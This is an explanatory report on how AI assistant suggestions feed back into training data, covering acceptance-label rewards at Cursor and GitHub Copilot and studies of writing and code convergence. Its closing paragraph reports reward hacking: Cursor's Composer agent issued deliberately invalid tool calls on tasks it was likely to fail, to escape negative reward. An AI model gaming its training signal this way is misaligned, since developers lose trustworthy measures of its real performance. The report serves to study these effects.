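# Feedback loops when assistant suggestions shape the text and code later used for training

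## How suggestions return to the model that made them

An AI writing or coding assistant is a program that suggests text or code to people as they write. Companies train these assistants on what people write. People now write with the assistants switched on, so some of what a company collects to train its next model began as a suggestion from an earlier one. This creates a feedback loop, in which a model learns partly from behaviour it caused. In *Human-AI coevolution*, Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues (2025) describe the same cycle for recommender systems, the programs that pick videos, products or driving routes. Users' choices supply the training data, and the trained system then influences their next choices.

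### What an assistant does and how developers train it

An assistant uses a language model to compute how likely each possible continuation of the text is. In a code editor, the programmer types part of a line and the model's continuation appears after the cursor as greyed-out "ghost text". The programmer can accept the suggestion with one keystroke, usually Tab, and may then rewrite part of it, or can ignore it and keep typing. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026), a study of an industry partner's logs, reports that the logs contain the code before the cursor, the suggestion, the fraction of it that the programmer kept, and any changes made before the next suggestion. Writing assistants suggest the end of a sentence in much the same way. A coding agent does more at a time, editing files and running commands on instruction, and the programmer judges the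 finished change.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international group of experts, describes the stages in which developers build the underlying model. In pretraining, they spend weeks or months adjusting the model's internal numbers until it predicts an immense collection of text, code and other material from across the internet well. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of examples chosen for a particular job, such as filling a gap in the middle of a program. Reinforcement learning rewards or penalizes the model's own answers and makes the rewarded kind more likely. The reward can come from a person's rating or from an automatic check, such as whether the code passes its tests. It can also come from a user pressing the Tab key to accept a suggestion.

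### The four links

For a suggestion to come back to a model, four things have to happen in order.

1. Suggestion: the deployed model shows a user a continuation.
2. Shift: the user's work comes out different from what it would have been without the suggestion.
3. Return: the work, or a record of the user's reaction, reaches a training set.
4. Retraining: a company fits a model again on data gathered after the earlier version went into use, and deploys the result.

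Suggestions can return to a model by two routes. In the label route, the assistant's maker can store a record of whether the user kept or dismissed each suggestion, called an acceptance label, and turn it into a reward or a training example. In the corpus route, a user publishes an article or program containing suggestions, a crawler copies it, and a developer adds it to the corpus, the collection of text on which a later model trains.

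Suggestions return to the model much faster through the label route than through the corpus route. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, reports that the company behind the code editor Cursor takes 1.5 to 2 hours to roll out a new version to users and collect the data for the next training step. For the company's coding agent, which handles longer tasks, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report a cycle of about five hours in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Jain calls Cursor's approach unusual and says that most providers train on fixed datasets and release a new model every few months. The corpus route takes longer still, because text and code must be published, collected and used in pretraining before the model is released.

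The company that runs the assistant holds the acceptance labels. GitHub, the code-hosting company that Microsoft owns, makes an assistant called Copilot. From 24 April 2026, GitHub trains on the prompts, suggestions and code snippets of individual subscribers who do not opt out. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) excludes code stored in a private repository (a project folder closed to the public) from training, but snippets that pass through Copilot while the owner works in that repository may be included. The label route can therefore bring in code that web crawlers cannot reach. GitHub adds that it may share these data with corporate affiliates, including Microsoft, but not with outside model providers.

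Anyone can collect published work, so a suggestion from one firm's assistant can end up in a competitor's training data. Suggestions that are published therefore reach whichever models train on public text and code, which may not include the model that made them.

The routes also differ in whether a company can tell which words the model wrote. On the label route it can, because its own system generated them, and it can track what happens to them. GitHub's *The road to better completions*, for example, describes a measure of how many suggested characters users accept and then keep. Publication usually removes this information, because public files seldom mark which lines were accepted suggestions. The same article describes a training corpus of nearly ten million repositories, which GitHub filtered to remove duplicates and favour modern, idiomatic code, but it mentions no step that separates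 assistant-written lines from the rest. In principle, a model's developer can mark its output in advance. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) reports that researchers at Google began to watermark the company's machine translations with a hidden, detectable pattern because they worried that the translation model would later train on its own output.

Acceptance labels are exact, but they exist only for suggestions that the assistant showed. If an assistant never offers a particular phrasing or tool, it gathers no evidence on whether users would have liked it. Pedreschi and colleagues describe a similar problem in an older example, a simulation of predictive policing. Officers go each day to the districts with the highest predicted crime, the crimes they discover there enter the records, and the records feed the next prediction. The simulated distribution of crime drifts away from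 the historical one because officers find crime where the program sends them.

### One library, followed around the loop

Suppose a programmer wants to load a table of sales figures and add them up by region. In the programming language Python, she could do this with pandas, a library (a package of ready-made code) from 2010, or with Polars, a similar library from 2020. Without an assistant's suggestion, she would have used Polars.

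When a programmer types the first line, the assistant could plausibly suggest importing pandas. In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) gave eight language models 525 Python tasks, after removing every task whose description named a library used in its reference solution. The models used pandas in 58% of the tasks and Polars in none, although Polars was gaining GitHub stars, a rough sign of interest among programmers, twice as fast as pandas. The models date from 2024 or earlier and the prompts told them to use some external library, so the percentages should not be taken to describe today's products.

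The programmer knows pandas well enough, and she presses Tab to accept the suggested import. This affects later suggestions too, because each one takes the code above it as context, and that code now imports pandas. By the end of the hour she has a working pandas program, and she commits it to the history of a public project.

Her work can return to the model by either route. On the label route, the company logs a positive label for a pandas import in this kind of context, and nothing about Polars, which the assistant didn't suggest. On the corpus route, a crawler copies the repository some months later, and the file enters a corpus as another example of a programmer choosing pandas. Retraining on either record makes the model slightly more likely to suggest a pandas import the next time someone starts to load a table.

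A single accepted suggestion has no measurable effect. The worry is that the same nudge is repeated across millions of files, but evidence of a combined effect is thin. Twist and colleagues raise the risk of a feedback loop that entrenches a few dominant libraries, but they did not measure one. Some evidence points the other way. In *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Twist and Zhang (2025) examined 26,760 pull requests (proposed changes to a project) written by coding agents and found that the agents used a surprisingly diverse set of libraries. The agents imported a library in 29.5% of the pull requests but added a new dependency, a library the project did not already use, in only 1.3%. A likely explanation is that established projects already have their libraries and agents keep to them. If so, a model's own habits have the most influence at the start of a project,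 a situation Twist and colleagues tested along with isolated tasks.

### Preserving a habit, amplifying it, destroying variety

If the loop closes, whether things get steadily worse depends on how the model turns what it learned into suggestions.

Taori and Hashimoto give the example of photographs of female healthcare workers, any of whom could be a doctor or a nurse, in a dataset with twice as many nurses as doctors. A classifier that always gives the most likely answer labels every new photograph "nurse". If those labels are added to the dataset, the share of nurses rises, which amplifies the original bias. A model that behaves like a sampler, giving each answer as often as it appears in the data, labels a random two thirds of the new photographs "nurse", so the bias stays the same.

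The same arithmetic applies to libraries. Suppose a corpus holds 300 files that load a table, 200 with pandas and 100 with Polars, and a model writes the next 300. A model that samples in proportion to the corpus adds 200 pandas files and 100 Polars files, so pandas keeps its two-thirds share. A model that always picks the more common library adds 300 pandas files, raising the share to 83%, and another 300 raise it to 89%. If this second model writes only half of the new files and people write the rest unaided, in the original proportions, the pandas share still rises, but the human-written files keep it below five sixths however many rounds follow.

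That ceiling depends on Taori and Hashimoto's stated assumption that new human examples keep following the original distribution. The assumption fits photo tagging fairly well but programming less well, because someone who has accepted suggested pandas imports for a year may type one on a day when the assistant is off. Autocomplete tools that display a single best guess also behave more like the model that always picks the most common option than like the one that samples. Neither point shows that assistants amplify anything in practice, but both make it unsafe to assume without checking that the ceiling applies to them.

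Training on model output can remove variety from the data even when it barely shifts a ratio. If one file in the 300 uses an obscure library, a perfectly faithful sampler that writes 300 new files has about a 37% chance of never using it ((299/300)^300 ≈ 0.37). If that happens and the developer then trains only on the new files, the library is permanently lost from the data, though the pandas share may hardly have moved. Researchers use the term "model collapse" for the severe form of this, in which repeated training on model output makes a model less varied or less accurate.

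Using few libraries does not by itself show such a loss. Twist and colleagues found that each model used 32 to 39 distinct libraries across the 525 tasks, and interpreted this as a lack of diversity. But the reference solutions to those tasks use 34, so by this measure the models were about as diverse. There is better evidence that the models concentrate on a few libraries. They used NumPy, a library for numerical work, on 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solutions did not use it.

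A loop that preserves existing ratios can also do harm. Programmers' preferences change, and if unaided programmers would by now be moving towards Polars, a loop that reproduces the old two-to-one ratio slows that shift. Comparing the corpus only with its own past would miss this effect, because the ratio would not have changed.

Researchers disagree about which of these outcomes to expect. The general theory, performative prediction, studies models whose deployment changes the data that developers later use to train and judge them. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) survey it in *Performative Prediction*. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, notes that some researchers fear amplification and others collapse, but argues that if some part of the outcome does not depend on the model, suitably controlled retraining will instead settle in the direction of that part.

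### When there really is a loop

A feedback loop requires that a model's output change later training data, and that the changed data in turn change the next model. Identifying a loop therefore means asking what programmers would have written without the assistant, and what the next model would have been like had it trained on that instead. For example, a model writing a lot of pandas code is not enough to show a loop, because pandas code is already common.

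Many situations look like feedback loops but fail the test. If the programmer had meant to use pandas all along, her acceptance is logged and her file enters the corpus, but she would have written the same file without the suggestion. The model's tendency to suggest pandas then comes from older human code. In other cases the assistant does change the work, but the work never reaches the training data. GitHub does not train on interaction data from its Business and Enterprise customers, so a suggestion that changes a bank's internal software stays out of the training data unless the bank publishes the code or a programmer carries the habit to a public project. Altered files can also enter the training data in numbers too small to change the retrained model's behavior.

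Pedreschi and colleagues write that to tell these cases apart, a study would need three things for each turn of the loop: the recommendations users saw, how users reacted, and how the platform retrained on those reactions. They found that existing datasets typically hold only users' choices, not the recommendations that came before them, and that nobody outside the platforms knows how often the platforms retrain. A company that runs an assistant has all of this on the label route, but GitHub and Cursor have mostly published summary figures from it, such as changes in acceptance rate. Outside researchers can download public code in bulk, but the files do not record what the assistant showed or what the programmer had intended to write.

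## How suggestions change what people write

Experiments can estimate what people would have written without an assistant. Researchers randomly give some people an assistant and others none, so a consistent difference between the two groups' texts must come from the assistant. The experiments below all concern English prose or speech. The evidence on code style comes from observing how public repositories change over time, and it is weaker.

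### Experiments with writing assistants

The concern is older than today's assistants. In 2020 Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos found that people who captioned images with a predictive keyboard, which offers likely next words, wrote shorter captions with fewer rare words, as Padmakumar and He (2023) recount in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*

Padmakumar and He then hired 38 native English speakers with experience in writing or copyediting for an experiment and collected 300 argumentative essays of roughly 300 words, on topics such as what students should learn at school. In each session a writer produced one essay alone, one with GPT-3 and one with InstructGPT, in random order. GPT-3 is a base model, which has had only pretraining, while OpenAI fine-tuned InstructGPT on human feedback. When writing with a model, writers could press Tab to see five possible continuations.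 They had to do this at least five times per essay but could reject all the suggestions.

Writers accepted suggestions from GPT-3 and InstructGPT about 70% of the time, and each model supplied about a third of the characters in the finished essays. Only InstructGPT made the essays significantly more alike. The researchers summarized each essay as a list of key points and scored how much the lists overlapped, from 0 to 1. The score was 0.154 for essays written alone, 0.158 with GPT-3 and 0.166 with InstructGPT. The shift is small, but it also appears in the phrasing. The phrase "keep up with the news" occurs 6 times in the essays written alone and 14 times in the InstructGPT essays.

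Writers took slightly more text from GPT-3 than from InstructGPT, so the GPT-3 result shows that borrowing from one shared model did not by itself reduce variety. The difference was in the suggestions. The five continuations InstructGPT offered at a time resembled one another much more than GPT-3's did. Like the earlier model that always picked the more common library, InstructGPT favoured a narrow set of answers, and in its case the narrowing came with fine-tuning on people's ratings.

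A shared assistant can also pull people towards the habits of one group. For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) recruited 60 lifelong residents of India and 58 of the United States. They gave 65 of them, chosen at random, autocomplete suggestions of up to ten words from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Everyone wrote about a favourite food, a favourite public figure and a favourite festival, then an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. The model's instructions named the topic but no country, and the model always suggested pizza or sushi first as the favourite food and Christmas first as the festival.

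The researchers used a model to turn each essay into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then compared Indian and American essays on the same topic. Their average similarity rose from 0.48 without suggestions to 0.54 with them, out of a maximum of 1. To see how far each group had moved, the researchers compared assisted essays from one country with unassisted essays from the other. Suggestions brought Indian writing 0.22 standard deviations closer to unassisted American writing, and American writing 0.12 closer to unassisted Indian writing (a standard deviation measures how widely scores normally vary).

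They also trained a simple classifier to tell which country a writer came from. Its accuracy fell from 90.6% on unassisted essays to 83.5% on assisted ones. On the leave emails alone, which don't mention dishes or festivals that could reveal the writer's country, it fell from 82.9% to 60%. Always guessing "Indian" would have scored about 55% on the assisted emails.

The test of the rise in similarity treats 6,960 pairs of essays as independent observations, but each essay appears in at least 24 of the pairs, so the evidence is weaker than the reported significance suggests. GPT-4o supplied about half the text in the assisted Indian essays and 42% in the American ones. Much of the convergence could therefore come from similarities within GPT-4o's own text, without any change in how people write unaided.

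Suggestions also changed the content. Unassisted Indian writers described Diwali through worship of the goddess Laxmi, while assisted ones wrote more generally of sweets, gifts and family. Three assisted essays named sushi as a favourite food, but none by unassisted Indian participants did. The groups had only 24 and 36 Indian participants, so these counts are tentative evidence.

Suggestions can change the opinions people express as well as their style. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people in the United States to reply to a mock discussion post on whether social media is good for society. Of these, 507 wrote without help, 508 had an assistant based on a version of GPT-3 and steered by hidden instructions towards arguing that social media is good, and 491 had one steered the opposite way. A suggestion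 appeared about a second and a half after the writer paused, and each press of Tab accepted one more word. Another 500 people then judged which side the sentences took.

People writing alone argued that social media is good in 28% of their sentences and bad in 38%. The researchers' regression estimated that writing with an assistant favourable to social media, or with one critical of it, roughly doubled the likelihood of arguing the assistant's side. In a survey taken afterwards without an assistant, 45% of those who had written with the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, against 35% of those who had written alone. The favourable assistant shifted survey answers by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one by 0.19, less than half the shift in the posts.

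Jakesch and colleagues used a strong manipulation to see what such a system could do. Of the complete sentences the assistants suggested, 86% argued the assigned side, a share that an ordinary product would be unlikely to match on a contested question. The experiment therefore gives little idea of how far everyday assistants move opinion. But it shows that people can miss a heavy bias. Even among participants whose view the assistant opposed, only 30% called its suggestions unbalanced.

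Newer studies mostly find that language models make people's writing more alike. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports randomized trials in which the models had this effect and also influenced the views people expressed. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) summarizes an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which model-generated ideas improved individual stories but made the stories more similar to one another. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) found that, across 6,875 essays, AI help raised quality but made some structural features more uniform. A different prompt to the same model could make structure more varied instead, so the amount of convergence depends partly on how a company sets up its assistant.

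### Style in public code

Code is a convenient place to look for changes in how people write, because programmers must name everything they create. A Python programmer might call a function `load_sales`, in snake_case, or `loadSales`, in camelCase. *code_transformed* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined 22,074 GitHub repositories linked to research papers from 2020 to 2025. The share of Python function names in snake_case rose from 40.7% in the first quarter of 2023 to 49.8% in the third quarter of 2025. Language models also tend to use snake_case and longer names, so the code moved closer to the models' style.

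In a broader study, *Converging Naming Styles, Persistent Network Locality*, Tamura and Tsugawa (2026) found that naming styles converged as well as shifted. They sampled public repositories in six programming languages and described each one's naming style with 27 measurements, such as average name length and the share of names in camelCase. They then calculated the average distance between repositories created in the same quarter. For Python, this distance fell by 19.7% between early 2023 and the third quarter of 2025. In the other five languages, the most recent repositories were also closer together than those just before them, but the declines started at different times, and JavaScript had an earlier decline that ended before the recent one.

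Neither trend shows that assistants caused the change. Xu and colleagues note that some of the trends began before language models were in wide use. Python's official style guide has long recommended snake_case for function names, and tools that check code against it could raise its share without any AI. The population of programmers may also have changed. If more beginners, or more people who generate a whole project from a single prompt, started publishing projects after 2023, the average style would change even if experienced programmers kept their habits.

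The comparisons also have problems. Xu and colleagues based their picture of "human" style on solutions submitted to programming contests before 2020. They acknowledge that this code reflects poor style, so almost any tidier code would look model-like beside it. Tamura and Tsugawa grouped repositories by creation date but analysed the code as it stood when they downloaded it. In about a third of the older repositories they checked, the latest change fell in a different quarter from the creation date, so part of the difference between old and new repositories may be due to age.

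Tamura and Tsugawa also compared repositories created in September 2025 by whether their commit messages (the short notes that programmers attach to changes) mentioned ChatGPT, Claude, Codex, Copilot or DeepSeek. Repositories with such mentions had longer names in all six languages. In Python, their average function name had 16.0 characters, against 13.7 in the others. But a message may mention ChatGPT because the software connects to it, and many people use assistants without saying so. People who mention their tools may also differ from those who do not.

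An arbitrary choice makes a cleaner test of the influence of suggestions, because programmers have no practical reason to converge on it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) tracks one such choice on Kaggle, a data-science competition site. Programs that use random numbers often set a "seed", a starting number that makes the results repeatable, and developers generally think its value is unimportant. The number 42 was already popular as a joke from Douglas Adams's novel. Its use accelerated sharply around the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and by May 2026 it appeared in 91.9% of submissions that set a seed. The rise can't be because 42 is a better seed, though copying between contestants might explain some of it.

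The same work found that Kaggle submissions grew more alike in their literal text but not in their approach to the problem. Similarly, *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* describes Sourati and colleagues' analysis of 880,000 texts, which found that language models made the writing more uniform but preserved its core content. In the essay experiments, however, the arguments also grew more alike. Kaggle contestants compete for a high score, which may push them to look for different methods, whereas paid essay writers gain nothing from an unusual argument.

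Convergence can also weaken the traces that writers' native languages leave in their English. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) compared abstracts from before and after language models arrived and found these traces weaker in the later ones. When a single model rewrote all the abstracts, the traces weakened by more than they had between the two periods. The researchers treat the rewriting result as an upper limit, since writers in practice use such tools selectively.

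### Words in speech

When a word that assistants favour appears in a published article, an assistant may have written it. Such words help researchers estimate how much text AI has written, but they are weak evidence of whether people's own word choices have changed. Speech is better evidence because people can't paste text into a conversation. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia*, studied more than 30,000 papers and 1,000 talks from machine learning conferences and found that words typical of language models, such as "significant", became more frequent in both. However, speakers may read conference talks from a script, which an assistant may have helped write.

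*Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) uses podcasts to avoid this problem. The revised version covers episodes up to April 2026. The researchers trained a program to recognize unscripted speech from the audio and kept 824,634 episodes. They also had OpenAI's models edit thousands of older human texts and scored each word by how much more often it appeared after editing. "Delve" came at or near the top.

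Researchers estimated how common "delve" would have been without ChatGPT by using what economists call a synthetic control. They combined words for which the models showed almost no preference, weighting them to match the use of "delve" before November 2022. The combined words' later frequency served as the estimate. In science and technology podcasts, 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release, "delve" appeared in about 44% more episodes than estimated. The increase was about 30% in education and business podcasts, while sports podcasts showed a slight decrease.

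The comparison words make this stronger evidence than a plain trend, because they pass through the same years and the same changes in podcasting. The researchers also repeated the analysis with 28 false release dates, each at least 18 months before ChatGPT's release. For the 36 words the models favoured most, the average change in trend was close to zero at the false dates and clearly positive at the real one. Of the 36 words, 28 rose, though only 13 of the rises were statistically credible. If ChatGPT also changed how often people use the comparison words, the estimates are off by an unknown amount, as Yakura and colleagues acknowledge.

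Use of "delve" peaked around mid-2024 and then fell, to 15% below the predicted level in science and technology podcasts by the last six months of data. The fall began around the time that OpenAI made GPT-4o free and the public came to recognize "delve" as a sign of AI writing. Later models used the word less, and some speakers may have started to avoid it. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" have stayed above their predicted levels.

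### Saved effort, anchoring and learning

An assistant can change someone's work in at least three ways. A programmer who would have used Polars might accept a suggested pandas import to save effort, since pressing one key is easier than typing a different line. The suggestion might also anchor her, making the first option she saw her starting point, which could happen even if she dismissed it and typed the line herself. Or she might have learned a habit, so that pandas now comes to mind even when the assistant is off.

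If a programmer accepts a model's suggestions only to save effort, the code she writes without them can slow the growth of the model's bias when it is used for later training. It can't do this if she has learned to write the way the model suggests.

If suggestions change writing by saving effort, the changes should appear mainly in accepted text and weaken when people take more care. Padmakumar and He could check the first prediction because their software logged whether the writer or the model produced each character. The extra repetition in the InstructGPT essays came from the model's text. The phrases that writers typed themselves were distributed the same way whether they worked alone or with either model. This is the most reassuring finding in these experiments, though Padmakumar and He caution that repeated use over time might have other effects.

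Jakesch and colleagues used the time participants took as a rough measure of care. On a scale from −1 (social media is bad) to 1 (good), the assistant shifted posts by 0.38 for people who finished in under 160 seconds and by 0.20 for those who took four to six minutes. Haste seems to account for part of the effect, but participants chose their own pace, and the quick ones may have had weaker opinions to begin with.

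Anchoring is harder to isolate because people who see a suggestion can usually also accept it. *Interaction-Required Suggestions for Control, Ownership, and Awareness in Human-AI Co-Writing* (2025) cites earlier studies that found suggested phrases can shape writers' thinking even when the writers don't use the phrases. But in logs kept by Agarwal and colleagues, the first celebrity suggested to Indian participants was almost always Western, and no participant ended up writing about the first person suggested. People with a definite favourite kept typing instead of accepting the suggestion. Anchoring may matter more when people have weak preferences, such as about the wording of an email or the value of a random seed.

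To test whether people have learned from a tool, researchers have to observe them without it. In a second part of their study, Yakura and colleagues had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup", chosen at random for each participant. After twelve rounds, the participants spent three minutes on arithmetic and pattern puzzles, then described new pictures aloud, without the chatbot, for an imagined human partner. They used the chatbot's word in 58% of descriptions and the alternative in 23%. Only 15 participants noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

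Saved effort in the ordinary sense cannot explain this, since the participants had no suggestion to accept. But three minutes is too short to distinguish a new habit from a word that is still fresh in the mind, and Yakura and colleagues describe the result as an early signal. The result does not contradict Padmakumar and He, who measured repeated phrases in essays where writers pursued their own arguments, because a choice between "mug" and "cup" is much easier to shift.

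Jakesch and colleagues also ran their opinion survey after participants had stopped using the assistant, but within the same sitting. If participants had learned new arguments from the suggestions, their posts should have drifted gradually towards the assistant's side, but the posts leaned that way from the first sentence. The researchers suggest that people may instead partly infer their opinions from what they have just written.

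A single experiment could separate the three mechanisms. One group would write without suggestions. A second would see suggestions but have to type out any they used. A third could accept suggestions with the Tab key. The difference between the first two groups would estimate anchoring, and the difference between the second and third would mostly reflect saved effort. All three groups would then write without any assistant, that day and again weeks later, and any difference that remained would be learning. None of the experiments described here included a group like the second or tested people again on a later day.

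It is therefore unknown how long the effects last after people stop using the tool. The podcast data cover more than three years, but most of the speakers could still use ChatGPT or hear from others who did, so the data measure the effects of continued exposure rather than what remains afterward. The decline in the use of "delve" suggests that at least some borrowed habits can reverse once people notice them and the models change.

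### When convergence helps

Convergence can have benefits. Programmers spend much of their time reading other people's code, and Tamura and Tsugawa point out that consistent naming may make a codebase easier to navigate and to work on together. Repositories that mentioned AI tools used more of the naming style already common in their language, rather than moving towards one style across languages. Those in Python used more snake_case function names than the rest (80.2% against 73.2%), and those in Java used more camelCase (85.6% against 77.8%). Xu and colleagues also found that a standard maintainability score, calculated from things like code length and branching, rose on GitHub after early 2023, though this is another time trend and open to the same doubts.

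Local coding habits have persisted so far. In five of the six languages, repositories whose owners had worked together, directly or through a few intermediaries, still resembled one another more than strangers' repositories did, even in the most recent and most uniform quarters. Existing code also seems to limit the models' influence on style, as it seems to limit their choice of libraries. When Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a human's Python solution to revise, the result was about twice as similar to the original as a solution the model wrote from scratch.

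Uniformity is more useful for some choices than others. Shared function names help every later reader. But an account of Diwali that could describe almost any family holiday is less useful than a specific one, and a library that becomes popular because assistants keep suggesting it may keep programmers from trying a better one. Even helpful uniformity changes the data the next model learns from. When nearly every file follows the same convention, it is no longer possible to tell from the files how many programmers would have chosen it themselves.

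## How acceptances and model judgements become training signals

The label route starts from records of how each user responded to each suggestion, which public files lack. Cursor and Microsoft have both published how they turn such records into training signals. Cursor rewards its models directly when users accept their suggestions. Microsoft, which trains the models behind Copilot's inline suggestions, relies mostly on other models to write and grade training examples, and uses acceptances to adjust the grader.

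### From a keypress to a reward

Cursor's Tab model runs every time a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, which Jain said in September 2025 amounted to more than 400 million requests a day. Each time, the model either proposes an edit or does nothing, and Cursor turns the outcome into a numerical reward. In Jain's simplified version, a suggestion earns 0.75 if the user accepts it and −0.25 if the user rejects it, while showing nothing earns 0.

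These rewards determine how likely an acceptance must be before a suggestion is worth showing. If the user would accept with probability p, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25. Showing nothing has a reward of zero, so showing the suggestion is better only when p is above 25%. A company that preferred a threshold of 40% could use rewards of 0.6 and −0.4 instead. Cursor's actual reward also depends on a suggestion's size and on further suggestions elsewhere in the code, so its threshold may not be exactly 25%.

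Cursor then trains the model with a policy gradient method. The model chooses its suggestions partly at random, and each training step makes the well-rewarded choices more likely and the badly rewarded ones less likely. In symbols, the step follows

∇J(θ) = E[ R(s, a) · ∇ log π(a | s, θ) ]

where θ is the model's internal numbers, s is the state of the programmer's code, and a is the action, meaning a particular suggestion or none. π(a | s, θ) is the probability that the model takes that action, R is the reward, and J is the average reward. The symbol ∇ gives the direction in which to change θ to increase a quantity fastest. So the formula takes the change that would make each suggestion more likely, multiplies it by the reward, and averages over all suggestions. After a rejection the reward is negative, which turns the change around.

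The average must be taken over suggestions that the current model would make. After each update, the old records come from a slightly different model, so Cursor needs on-policy data, produced by the version it is training. This is why it uses a rapid cycle of 1.5 to 2 hours. It is also why each step uses only suggestions that the latest version showed. The formula has no term for what the programmer would have typed without a suggestion.

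### What a higher accept rate shows

The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and its accept rate was 28% higher. If the number of requests stayed the same, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Jain does not give the underlying rates, but if the old model showed 100 suggestions and users accepted 25, the new one would show 79 and users would again accept about 25. They would have 54 unwanted suggestions to ignore instead of 75, which is an improvement because wrong suggestions break their concentration. But a model could achieve this just by leaving out the suggestions users were least likely to accept, without writing any better code.

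Copilot's releases followed a similar pattern. GitHub reports that the May 2025 release of next edit suggestions, the Copilot feature that predicts a programmer's next change, showed suggestions 18.8% less often and had a 23.2% higher acceptance rate. The November 2025 release showed them 24.5% less often and had a 26.5% higher acceptance rate. By the same multiplication, users accepted about as many suggestions as before after the May release and 4 to 5% fewer after the November release. GitHub cut back on purpose because developers had complained that the tool offered too much.

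Accept rate is also a poor target when a company optimizes heavily for it. GitHub says it tuned the original Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realized this could favour many short, simple suggestions. It now also counts the characters that users accept and keep. This helps detect suggestions that people later regret, but not those that changed what they would have written. The programmer who would have used Polars and accepted a pandas import will probably keep every character of it, so the import counts as a complete success.

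Acceptances also depend on how the editor displays suggestions. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (Microsoft CodeAI and VS Code teams, 2026) reports experiments that randomly assigned users to different versions of the editor while keeping the model the same. When the editor stopped showing ignored suggestions again in a different visual form, dismissals per user fell by 22.4%. When it waited for the whole response instead of showing ghost text as it arrived, users accepted 10.2% fewer suggestions. A model trained on these labels as if they reflected only the code would therefore learn partly from the effects of the editor.

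### Selection by showing

A threshold determines which suggestions users can accept, and so which ones produce any evidence. This can exaggerate a small difference. Suppose that when programmers start a file to load a table, 28% accept a pandas import if the editor shows one, and 22% accept a Polars import. With Cursor's simplified reward, showing pandas 10,000 times earns 2,800 × 0.75 − 7,200 × 0.25 = 300 points, while showing Polars as often loses 300. A model trained to maximize the reward therefore always shows pandas and never Polars, although their acceptance rates differ by only six percentage points.

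The company's logs will then hold thousands of pandas acceptances and none for Polars. Suppose that a year of seeing pandas makes programmers more comfortable with it, so 34% accept it, while fewer people learn Polars, so 18% would accept it. The gap has grown from 6 points to 16. If the company tested Polars again, its decision to drop the library would seem correct. Further rounds could stabilize the gap or keep widening it, depending on how strongly exposure changes taste.

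The reward also favours a single answer when both options clear the threshold. If programmers accepted pandas 40% of the time and Polars 35%, a model that offered a mixture would receive less reward than one that always offered pandas. Training on this reward therefore pushes a model to always pick the most popular option instead of sampling in proportion to people's choices, which amplifies the majority.

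Some randomness in the model's choices helps, because the model keeps getting evidence about the unpopular option, but that evidence becomes sparse as the model shows the option less often. Suppose the model shows the Polars import with probability q and otherwise shows nothing, and a fraction p of programmers would accept the import. The policy gradient's push on the log-odds of showing it is then q(1 − q)(p − 0.25). If Polars improved and 40% of programmers would now accept it, the push would be 0.0375 for a model that showed it half the time, but about 0.0015, or 25 times weaker, for a model that showed it 1% of the time. This arithmetic may overstate the problem, because a real model uses the same parameters for all its suggestions, so what it learns about Polars in one kind of file may carry over to another.

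A programmer who firmly prefers Polars can also get it with a few extra keystrokes. Once she types "import po", she is much more likely to accept a Polars suggestion, and the model can offer to finish the line. Selection by showing should matter most for people who have not decided what they want, and suggestions seem to influence these people most.

The practice is older than Cursor's model. Jain recounts that in 2022 Parth Thakkar took apart Copilot's editor extension and found a small model that computed a score from 11 features, including the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. If the score was below 15%, Copilot showed no suggestion. Jain guesses that the score estimated the chance of acceptance. If so, a user who had just rejected a suggestion may have been less likely to see the next one.

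*Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) summarizes several filters that hide completions users are likely to reject. Mozannar and colleagues, some of them at GitHub, reported that their filter could hide 25% of generated completions, and that users would have rejected 95% of those. Researchers can estimate such a figure from logs of completions that users saw. Once the filter is running, users don't see the hidden completions, so the company can't measure how often the filter hides one they would have accepted unless it shows a random sample of them anyway.

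None of this proves that learning only from shown suggestions has displaced any real coding idiom. Cursor's published figures cover the whole product, so outsiders can't check the effect on a particular library or style of loop. But the effect requires only a threshold for showing suggestions, which Cursor describes, and labels that exist only for shown suggestions, which follows from how the system works.

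### Training an agent on its users' reactions

Cursor later applied a similar approach to Composer, the model behind its coding agent. Companies usually train agents in simulated coding environments. Jackson and colleagues argued in March 2026 that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person directing the agent, so Cursor also trains on real sessions. It collects billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from users' interactions with the current version and converts their reactions into rewards. It then adjusts the model, runs a set of tests to check that it hasn't got worse, and deploys it, all within the five-hour cycle.

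Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with A/B tests, which give different versions to different users. With the new version, the agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and responses came 10.3% faster. Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error, and the first two changes are small. The results are still better evidence than a rising reward in training because they come from comparing versions among real users.

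Composer twice found ways to get a better reward without doing better work, which researchers call reward hacking. In one case, the problem involved tool calls, the structured requests an agent makes to read a file or run a command. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid tool calls, so they could not bring a negative reward. Composer learned to issue an invalid call on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

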